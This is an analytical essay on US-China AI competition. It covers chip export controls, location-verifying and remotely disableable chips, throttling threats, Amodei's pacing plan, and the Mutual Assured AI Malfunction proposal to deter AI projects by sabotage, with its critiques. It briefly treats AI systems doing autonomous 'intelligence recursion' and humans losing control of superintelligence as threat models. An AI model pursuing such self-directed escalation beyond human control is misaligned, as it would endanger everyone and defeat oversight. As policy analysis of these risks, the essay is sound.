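In December Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) took this as a sign that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy. But China's internet regulator had again told companies in September not to buy Nvidia chips (ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*), and China reportedly planned to limit purchases of some newly approved chips (FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025)).

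In January 2026 the United States wrote the change into its regulations. BIS had presumed it would refuse licenses for chips of this class but would now judge applications case by case (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). In May the Commerce Department approved sales to Chinese technology companies, a decision that a security expert called "a complete own goal" in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*.

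Bonnie Jenkins, a former State Department arms control official, writes in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that a government that relaxes security controls to accommodate business has to explain whose interests it is serving. The chip sales also sent Beijing a mixed message. By mid-2026, it could reasonably have concluded that Washington would sell its second-best chips for the right offer. But the December deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the best lithography machines stayed off the market, so China still didn't know how far the sales would go.

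### The tightening of November 2026

The policy changed direction again after a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. China would have had good reason to doubt that BIS would enforce its rules strictly.

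A new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. It requires data centers anywhere to get a license before providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Sellers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. The rule came with no demand, so it was a return to denial. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

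Much of what the rule stopped had been legal. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* that the United States had largely chosen the system that let Malaysian data centers serve Chinese AI companies. A Chinese developer that relied on this system lost its supply of computing power even though it had broken no rule. The American side saw the change as closing a gap that should have been closed earlier, but a Chinese official might see it as a reason to doubt any arrangement that Washington could later call a loophole.

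The rule also gives data centers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off Chinese customers. The training run described earlier takes three months, so a company that expects to lose access has a reason to start a large run now and almost enough time to finish it.

The licenses for H200 sales remain in force, and the truce over tariffs and rare earths expires on January 10. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated, and Beijing has vowed to retaliate against new chip curbs. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told its reporters that China had learned not to fulfill its side of a promise all at once. If Washington becomes tougher, Beijing can still bargain with whatever it has not yet delivered.

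### How much computing power China has lost

Chinese AI companies use chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and from Nvidia. They bought some of the Nvidia chips legally, rented some abroad and got others through smugglers. Rhodium Group compares the total computing power available to Chinese firms with the American installed base in two scenarios. In one, the United States lets China rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it stops smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the H200 licenses.

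| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade access for other benefits | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce the controls strictly | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two is more likely, because the administration fears retaliation and keeps changing advisers.

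Smuggling accounts for part of the difference between the rows. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). That is about a million chips at the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used earlier for data centers. If China used them only for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, with 30,000 chips per run, it could carry out about 35 runs at once.

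Export controls on this pattern therefore wouldn't enforce a training cap. They reduce how much AI research China can do overall, and probably the size of its largest runs, but China would still have enough chips to break a treaty cap of 10²⁶ FLOP many times over. In the decision rule, q for a single forbidden run is close to zero unless somebody also monitors the chips already in China. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also notes that the controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

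The Chinese AI company DeepSeek's experience suggests that the shortage hurts training most. In 2025 it failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei mainly for inference, or running a finished model to answer users (UTS (2025)). Inference is easier to move because many small groups of chips can work separately, whereas a training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Using Huawei chips for inference still helps with training because it frees Nvidia chips for training runs.

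### Whether the controls help China catch up

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that restricting sales pushes China to build its own chip industry sooner. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, but once it has switched to Huawei, the United States loses the sale and can no longer threaten to cut it off. An essay in Fortune (2026) describes global dependence on American technology as leverage that Washington would give up. The footnotes of *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cite evidence on both sides, including a Brookings article arguing that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

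China's behavior is the best evidence against the view that selling it American chips holds back its chip industry. If access to those chips were enough to do that, letting companies buy them would have undermined Beijing's plans, and Beijing did discourage purchases. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said that some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry (EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026)). China was also subsidizing chipmakers years before 2022. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing became much more determined after the first controls and that sales resumed too late, in 2025, to change that. This is plausible, but it is an argument against the 2022 controls and gives the United States little reason to sell chips now.

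Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the critics' argument. If they are entirely right that Chinese chipmaking grows quickly under strict US enforcement and slowly without it, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still produce a much larger advantage in 2027, which matters greatly to anyone who expects the decisive developments in AI within a few years. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades would worry more about what happens after 2030, when, under strict enforcement, China would have a strong chip industry and no longer need Nvidia.

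Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, finds that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with investment at home. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that the present controls let important technology leak to China while removing some of American firms' incentive to invest. Leaky controls also weaken denial because they give China nearly as strong a motive to replace American chips as strict controls would, and more chips to work with in the meantime.

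### Chips that report where they are

To help stop smuggling, an enforcer could check where chips are by timing their replies to a trusted server. A chip can store a secret digital key and use it to sign each reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 150 kilometers between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. It therefore can't be in China, because the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

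A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a congested network can also delay replies. An unplugged chip doesn't reply at all, so the enforcer would have to decide how long to tolerate silence before sending an inspector. The method also can't identify who is using a chip, so every Malaysian data center that rented to a Chinese developer would have passed the check.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed location checks among the next things that AI safety advocates would ask for, and guessed that they would cost American companies little.

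Other proposals would let the manufacturer or a government disable a chip remotely. In one design, the chip runs only while it holds a valid digital license. If nobody renews the license, the chip slows down or stops. Disabling a chip this way would be physical prevention, like cutting the power to a cluster, except that the enforcer could reverse it in seconds and nobody would get hurt.

China objected to the mere possibility of hidden access to American chips. On July 31, 2025, within weeks of Washington's decision to allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors", and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia warned that building in a backdoor or kill switch would be a gift to hackers. It denied that its chips had either, though a Chinese buyer could not easily check this.

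The objection is sound, even if some of this may have been an excuse to steer business toward Huawei. An enforcer that can disable a violator's chips can also disable those of a state that has complied. An air strike is expensive and risks war, so a state that keeps its promises can expect some restraint. A switch has almost none of these drawbacks, so a threat to use it is more believable, but a promise not to use it is less believable. The United States might try to reassure China by requiring two keys to disable chips and giving China one, but China could then withhold its key whenever it was the violator. An international body would be a better holder of the second key if both governments trusted it.

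### Goldstein and Salib's throttling threat

On October 6, 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed using the controls as leverage in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They assume that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's access to chips to get a deal under which both countries slow down.

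The premise follows because a mutual slowdown would keep the trailing country behind. China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States in return for a lower risk of disaster, a benefit the United States would share. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), written a year and a half earlier by the same two writers, proposed that both countries back a single laboratory. Neither country would then be ahead, but the arrangement would require far more trust.

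The threat to restrict China's access to AI chips is compellence by denial: it would press China to accept a slowdown by making the AI race harder to win. It is also partly punishment, because it would hurt Chinese banks and carmakers that use AI chips.

The next table illustrates China's choice with invented numbers. Winning the race is worth 100 to China. Its chance of winning is 30 percent as things stand and 15 percent if the United States throttles China's chips. A mutual slowdown is worth 20 to China, but only 5 if the United States still throttles China's chips after China signs. As before, p is the chance of throttling if China refuses, and r is the chance if it complies.

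| p | r | Value of racing | Value of signing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | Refuses |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18 | 20 | Signs |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 18 | 17 | Refuses |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 | Refuses |

The first row is Goldstein and Salib's premise, and the second is their proposal. In the third, China has a 20 percent chance of suffering even if it complies, and the proposal fails once that chance exceeds about 13 percent. The last row is the policy many hawks want, in which the United States restricts chips as tightly as it can whatever China does. That policy gives China no reason to sign an agreement, though it may be a good way for the United States to stay ahead.

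The United States can't make full use of the same chips for both denial and leverage. To threaten tighter controls, it has to keep selling China some chips that it could later withhold. The November rule left it with less to restrict. Washington can still bargain by offering to lift existing controls, and in the table an offer of relief would work as well as a threat. But it would then have to release hardware to China after warning for years about what China would do with it.

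China has several reasons to expect a high r. Washington stopped H20 sales and resumed them within months, and it closed the Malaysian route after allowing it for years. Tech hawks say openly that they want the controls to protect the American lead, an aim China can't satisfy by slowing down. Congress could also overrule a president who wanted to keep the bargain. A writer for Townhall reminded someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

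The value of p is also uncertain. Chips are the most suitable thing to threaten because they connect the pressure to the demand, and the November rule shows that the administration will restrict them even during a summit. But China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, when the United States gave way within three weeks. The United States would need another supply of magnets before it could plan to restrict chips for as long as it takes.

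Taking the decision to withhold chips away from the White House could lower r. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would withhold large quantities of advanced chips from any state that had not been found to comply with international safeguards. A state that passed inspection would be entitled to its chips, and a president could not withhold them to win trade concessions such as more soybean sales. The chip-producing countries would have to accept this limit on their own bargaining power, and the American government has shown no sign of wanting to.

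Washington could also offer China better terms. With p and r both at zero, China signs once the slowdown is worth more than 30 to it, which could happen if the terms let it close part of the gap. American negotiators might find this harder to accept than making a threat, but Iran agreed to limits only after the United States moderated its demand.

A throttling threat may also create danger before anyone carries it out, because China would have an incentive to stockpile chips and perhaps to escalate. In an earlier essay, Rhodium Group warned that a cornered China would look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a conflict there could cut off the American supply too.

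### The global step in Amodei's plan

Three weeks before the throttling proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan that uses the controls differently. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The plan, which does not require anyone to halt training, has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

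*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The controls are therefore meant to give American companies time, whether or not China signs an agreement.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough estimate of that time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and both countries share the improvements, a country with one-sixth of the computing power can match today's leading model in a year. A country with one-twelfth needs ln 12 / ln 6 = 1.39 years, or about 17 months. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to widen the gap in computing power from 6 to 12 times in 2027, which would let American companies slow down by about five more months. This estimate ignores every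 difference between the countries except chips, and the gain is smaller if algorithms improve more than sixfold a year, as Amodei believes they now do.

Beijing rejected the plan within two days, and its Foreign Ministry dismissed the call for pacing as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) interpret this response as fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would then value a slowdown more, and the United States could obtain one with a smaller threat or none. Leicht points to an obstacle on the American side, where Trump has shown no interest in pacing.

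The two plans conflict. Amodei asks the United States to withhold chips now, while Goldstein and Salib's plan requires it to be willing to supply them if China slows down. The United States could combine the plans by imposing strict controls and stating exactly what would end them. But Amodei supports the controls partly because of the danger of a Chinese lead, and that danger would not disappear when China signed an agreement.

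Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes Amodei out of fear of the race itself. He agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead consists of or how it would produce military domination. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a lead large enough to let American companies slow down safely would also make China more likely to act.

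Skeptics of arms control object to the global step for the opposite reason. NIPP (2026), a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China strongly favors international limits on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse such a deal. Beijing's reaction in September fits their prediction better, although it was responding to an essay that also asked Washington to cut off China's access to chips. If the skeptics are right, a throttling threat would not be needed to get China to sign, and it would do little to stop China from cheating unless the United States could detect a secret training run and could still withhold something China needed.

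## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Export controls withhold the chips a rival's AI project needs. Attacking the project is more drastic. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated it, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes this line.

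Such a strike would be physical prevention, and announcing it beforehand would be deterrence by denial. The trigger would be fairly clear, because the agreement would specify what its members had banned. But under Yudkowsky's proposal, the country attacked would never have accepted the ban. Israel's bombing of Osirak was different, because Israel suspected that Iraq would break a promise it had made.

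### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states, mainly the United States and China, deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This would not require a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could have answered a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

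Hendrycks and colleagues fear a project that would give one state superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state might use the AI to invent weapons that left its rivals defenseless, or it might lose control of the AI, in which case everyone might die, including the rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a rival would act before knowing which of these would happen.

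*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. A cap on training compute might not catch this, because much of a recursion could consist of running models that are already trained.

An enforcer would start by spying on the project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, openly launch cyberattacks against it, bomb its data centers or power supply, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Climbing this "escalation ladder" one step at a time gives the other government a chance to back down.

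The proposal also includes measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would not fortify their data centers, and would build them far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Inspections and chip-location checks would help a rival tell a recursion from a data center that only runs a chatbot.

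Some of these measures have drawbacks. Placing data centers far from cities makes the threat of a strike more credible because a strike would kill fewer people. But it also makes striking on weak evidence more tempting, which slightly raises the risk that a compliant state will be attacked.

### Where the ladder changes from denial to coercion

The steps look like increasing amounts of the same thing, but they work in different ways:

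| Step | What the enforcer does | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing | None yet, though it makes the later steps more effective |
| Covert sabotage | Disrupts the project secretly | Physical prevention |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupts the project and lets the target know | Physical prevention, plus deterrence by denial of the next attempt |
| Physical strike | Destroys a data center or its power supply | Physical prevention, plus deterrence by denial of the next attempt |
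| Wider hostilities | Attacks assets unrelated to the project | Punishment |

An enforcer can also turn the threat into compellence by attaching a demand to any of these steps. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections.

Denial could turn into punishment without anyone planning it. An enforcer escalates when milder measures fail, and they will fail more often as developers improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. An enforcer that could not reach the data center might then threaten something easier to hit, such as a port.

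### MIRI's seven conditions

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, supports the aim of stopping dangerous projects but thinks MAIM would do it badly. He draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the research on military deterrence and finds problems with MAIM under each:

| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | AI abilities advance together, so work on ordinary programming tools also brings automated research closer |
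| The enforcer can monitor the line | Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will do, and foreign spies know less than they do |
| The enforcer can communicate the line clearly | A rival can automate its research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack |
| The target believes the enforcer is able to act | Developers can go back to a saved copy of the model or move to other hardware |
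| The target believes the enforcer is willing to act | Open attacks could start a war |
| The threatened cost exceeds the target's gain | Sabotage may only delay a project that promises world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Leaders who fear losing everything may accept extreme risks |

The last problem is the least certain because, as MIRI acknowledges, governments often avoid risk. A cautious leader might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the potential gain justified the attempt.

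The essay recommends drawing the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of chips in data centers. An enforcer can see these more easily than it can judge how far a rival has automated its research. The drawback is that states would also give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether a delay is enough to deter

MIRI's best argument is that a state would accept a delay if the stakes were total, as the proposal describes them. The rule for when a state holds back supports this, since denial has to be nearly perfect to deter a state when the prize is enormous. A state can also try again after a blocked attempt. If sabotage defeats 80 percent of attempts, a state that can make five has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

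Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a related point in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and is attacked, so it might as well continue. In the rule's terms, if an enforcer relies purely on denial, the target can lose at most K, the money and effort that go into the attempt.

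This overlooks the other uses of a data center. A government that stops voluntarily can still use its chips for hospitals and banks, which it can't do if it waits for a missile to destroy them. Counting the value of the building and its chips makes K much larger. The loss would matter most to a country that has trouble replacing chips, as China does under the export controls.

A delay can also be enough to deny a state the prize that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about, a monopoly on superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China was about six months behind the United States. If China could delay an American project by nine months, the United States could still finish it but would lose its lead. An American government that foresaw this would have less reason to race.

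But the argument applies only if the danger is a monopoly. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, a nine-month delay postpones the disaster by nine months, unless someone uses the time to make the system safer or to negotiate a limit. MIRI adds that in two simulation exercises, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both continued, but more slowly. As Abecassis says, this is a limited sample, and the players were not risking a real war.

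### Demanding inspection under threat

MIRI's other strong argument is that MAIM's plan for getting inspections is circular. Suppose the United States threatens to attack a Chinese recursion unless China admits inspectors. The threat would frighten China only if the United States could detect a recursion without inspectors, and in that case it would need them much less.

MIRI thinks the enforcer would have to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. This would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. The enforcer could instead make the refusal of inspection the red line. It can see a large data center by satellite, and it knows whether it has sent anyone inside. It could therefore threaten any large data center that stays closed to inspectors, without knowing what the chips are doing.

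That would remove the circularity for data centers the enforcer can find, but not for hidden ones. It would also mean bombing some data centers that were within the limits. A state that let inspectors in would show a possible attacker where its chips were and how to disable them. Iran has probably kept inspectors out partly for this reason. States would find inspections easier to accept if an international body carried them out and the enforcer never saw the floor plans.

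### What a rival could see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, focuses on what spies would miss. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had been watching China's AI industry for years. Progress could also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying also creates a problem, because an agent who copies files to check on a rival's progress may be stealing the means to catch up.

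The enforcer can therefore miss a real recursion or attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud service that needs a lot of chips. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if recursions were rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 large AI projects are recursions, and that an agency recognizes 90 percent of those but raises the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless ones. About 84 percent of its alarms would be false. A harmless project reviewed once a year would have a 34 percent chance of setting off an alarm within four years.

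False alarms raise r in the decision rule, even if the enforcer is completely sincere. Arnold also describes how the fear could reinforce itself. Each side knows that the other may strike if it suspects a breakthrough. This gives each a reason to strike before the other's suspicions grow, so a posture that encourages this fear is unstable.

The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would reduce false alarms, and Arnold's argument doesn't rule them out. But he points out that some of the AI-assisted verification they hope for doesn't exist yet. Until it does, rivals in the standoff would have to rely on ordinary spying.

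### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a state can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before it attacked an American data center, and it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. When Israel bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of them could retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

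The American government could also make such threats explicit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state attacks American AI infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, fortify its data centers and keep rivals uncertain about its progress. They call this option risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination. If both superpowers adopted it, neither could easily threaten the other's projects.

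Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates another argument from the RAND critique, that without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. An enforcer might not need to hit that many, since one successful attack might be enough to stop a single training run. But the targeted state could then restart the run elsewhere, and an enforcer that wanted to prevent this would soon have a long list of targets.

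He and his colleagues also noticed that if a state reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks, it could use the superintelligence to block the attack. MAIM therefore gives a state that has decided to cheat a reason to hurry and to take fewer precautions.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Six months after the original proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered these critics. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.)

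Hendrycks and Khoja's most successful reply is to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that made MAD work, among them clear attribution of attacks and forces that survive a first strike, and found that AI lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond, correctly in the case of deterrence by denial, that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. It stops a project before completion, and a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to start, whoever the saboteur is.

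This argument is less convincing for the escalation ladder, because under the proposal early attacks can also serve to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that doesn't know who attacked it, or thinks its equipment broke down, doesn't get that warning. Iran's engineers learned nothing about US red lines from Stuxnet while they thought the centrifuges were failing on their own.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. When they wrote in September 2025, many people saw the June strikes as a brief and successful operation. The comparison is now better evidence for MAIM's critics than for its supporters, because inspectors have since been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium and a much larger war has followed.

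They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence, since states would fear each other's projects and consider attacking them even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise expects a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

How much this helps MAIM depends on the alternative. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI publication, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a world of mutual sabotage threats with several others. They rated the risk of war as high both under sabotage threats and if the United States raced for dominance, but they rated the risk of losing control of AI as lower under sabotage threats. They rated both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are judgments by people who favor a halt, but they show how MAIM could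 be better than a race and worse than an agreement.

The RAND critique called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and a state that sabotages it is defending itself. Even if they are right, a defensive threat can still be coercive, and the target must still decide whether complying will make the enforcer stop. Each government would probably also see its own project as the defensive one.

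On red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

Vague threats can deter, but companies can automate research gradually, whereas a blackout is a single event that everyone notices. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines would work. Some said that an exact test, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but becomes a less accurate measure of the danger.

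MIRI warned that a recursion might be over before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. But the enforcer can't begin to respond until it notices the recursion. If a recursion took six months, and an agency needed four months to recognize it and the government two more to decide, they would be too late.

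Proponents of MAIM reply that it could be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. They expect threats against recursions, in which AI systems carry out AI research themselves, to push developers toward safer methods. They also argue that a state would use up resources protecting its project, and that it would reveal hostile intentions if it fortified its data centers and refused to talk.

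The argument about safer methods is reasonable, though it sets a lower goal than a treaty limit, which forbids the training run altogether. Fortification is poor evidence of hostility, because a company has to protect its models from criminals and terrorists as well as from foreign governments. Barnett and Scher observe that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. It is hard to see how engineers would build that, or why they would believe that only the intended spies would get in.

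Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can lead to cooperation, because rivals won't accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. They are right that an agreement needs enforcement. But in their reply they don't explain how an enforcer would get its first inspections without already knowing what to threaten. They also don't address the possibility that a nuclear-armed target would deter the sabotage.

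Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, suggests a different order in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. States would first agree on safety and security standards and on ways to verify compliance. A violator could then lose access to chips, face trade penalties and, in extreme cases, be threatened with military action. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the enforcer would be responding to a breach of a defined standard. A rival would find such a threat much easier to interpret, but states would have to reach the agreement without the pressure that MAIM supplies.

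### What game theory adds

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The incentives get worse when he adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first. When he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to prevent the spread of the technology becomes possible.

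Some invented payoffs show why shared danger matters. Each cell gives one state's results for its two choices:

| Shared danger | If the rival cooperates | If the rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate 3, sabotage 4 | Cooperate 1, sabotage 2 |
| Costs each side 2 unless both cooperate | Cooperate 3, sabotage 2 | Cooperate −1, sabotage 0 |

Sabotage is always the better choice for a state unless it and its rival face the shared danger. When they do, each does best by copying the other, so both peace and mutual sabotage can last. Each government will therefore hold back only if it recognizes the danger and believes that the other will hold back too. This is an assurance problem, which threats of sabotage may make worse.

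In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formula shows why a nuclear standoff is steadier than an AI race. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a chance π of disarming its enemy. The attack costs I, and retaliation costs D if the attack fails. The prize has to be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I at 10 and π at 0.5, the prize must be worth 1,020 when the loss from retaliation is 1,000, and 2,020 when the loss is 2,000. The worse the war would be, the more reason each side has to wait. In the paper's AI race, however, even the prospect of an enormous disaster gives a state no reason to wait, because waiting does not protect it from a disaster caused by its rival's AI.

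This is a good argument for having some way to stop a rival, which would make waiting safer. A treaty with inspectors could provide one, and so could sabotage if it worked reliably.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the problem from the leader's side. The leading state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to dominate its rival, but the rival doesn't. The leader can send a signal of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If domination would be a loss of 100 for the rival and war a loss of 30, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. A promise that requires no sacrifice shouldn't change its estimate, because an aggressive leader would make the same promise. A convincing signal has to require a sacrifice that an aggressive leader would be unwilling to make. Admitting foreign inspectors to the leading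 project might qualify.

### Whether a state would want to strike

This reasoning assumes that losing the race would be a catastrophe. The game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins and the loser remains unharmed. Governments that expected a safe loss would have much less reason to race or to sabotage.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that a state that lost the AI race would be reasonably safe if it had nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he says that to overcome that protection, AI would have to give the winner either a strike that disarmed its nuclear rival or an almost perfect defense against nuclear attack. Both would require thousands of parts to work together in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, it would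 have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. A worried state could also add decoys and submarines, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country. As an example of what a small arsenal can do, Fearon cites North Korea, which is poor but very hard to invade.

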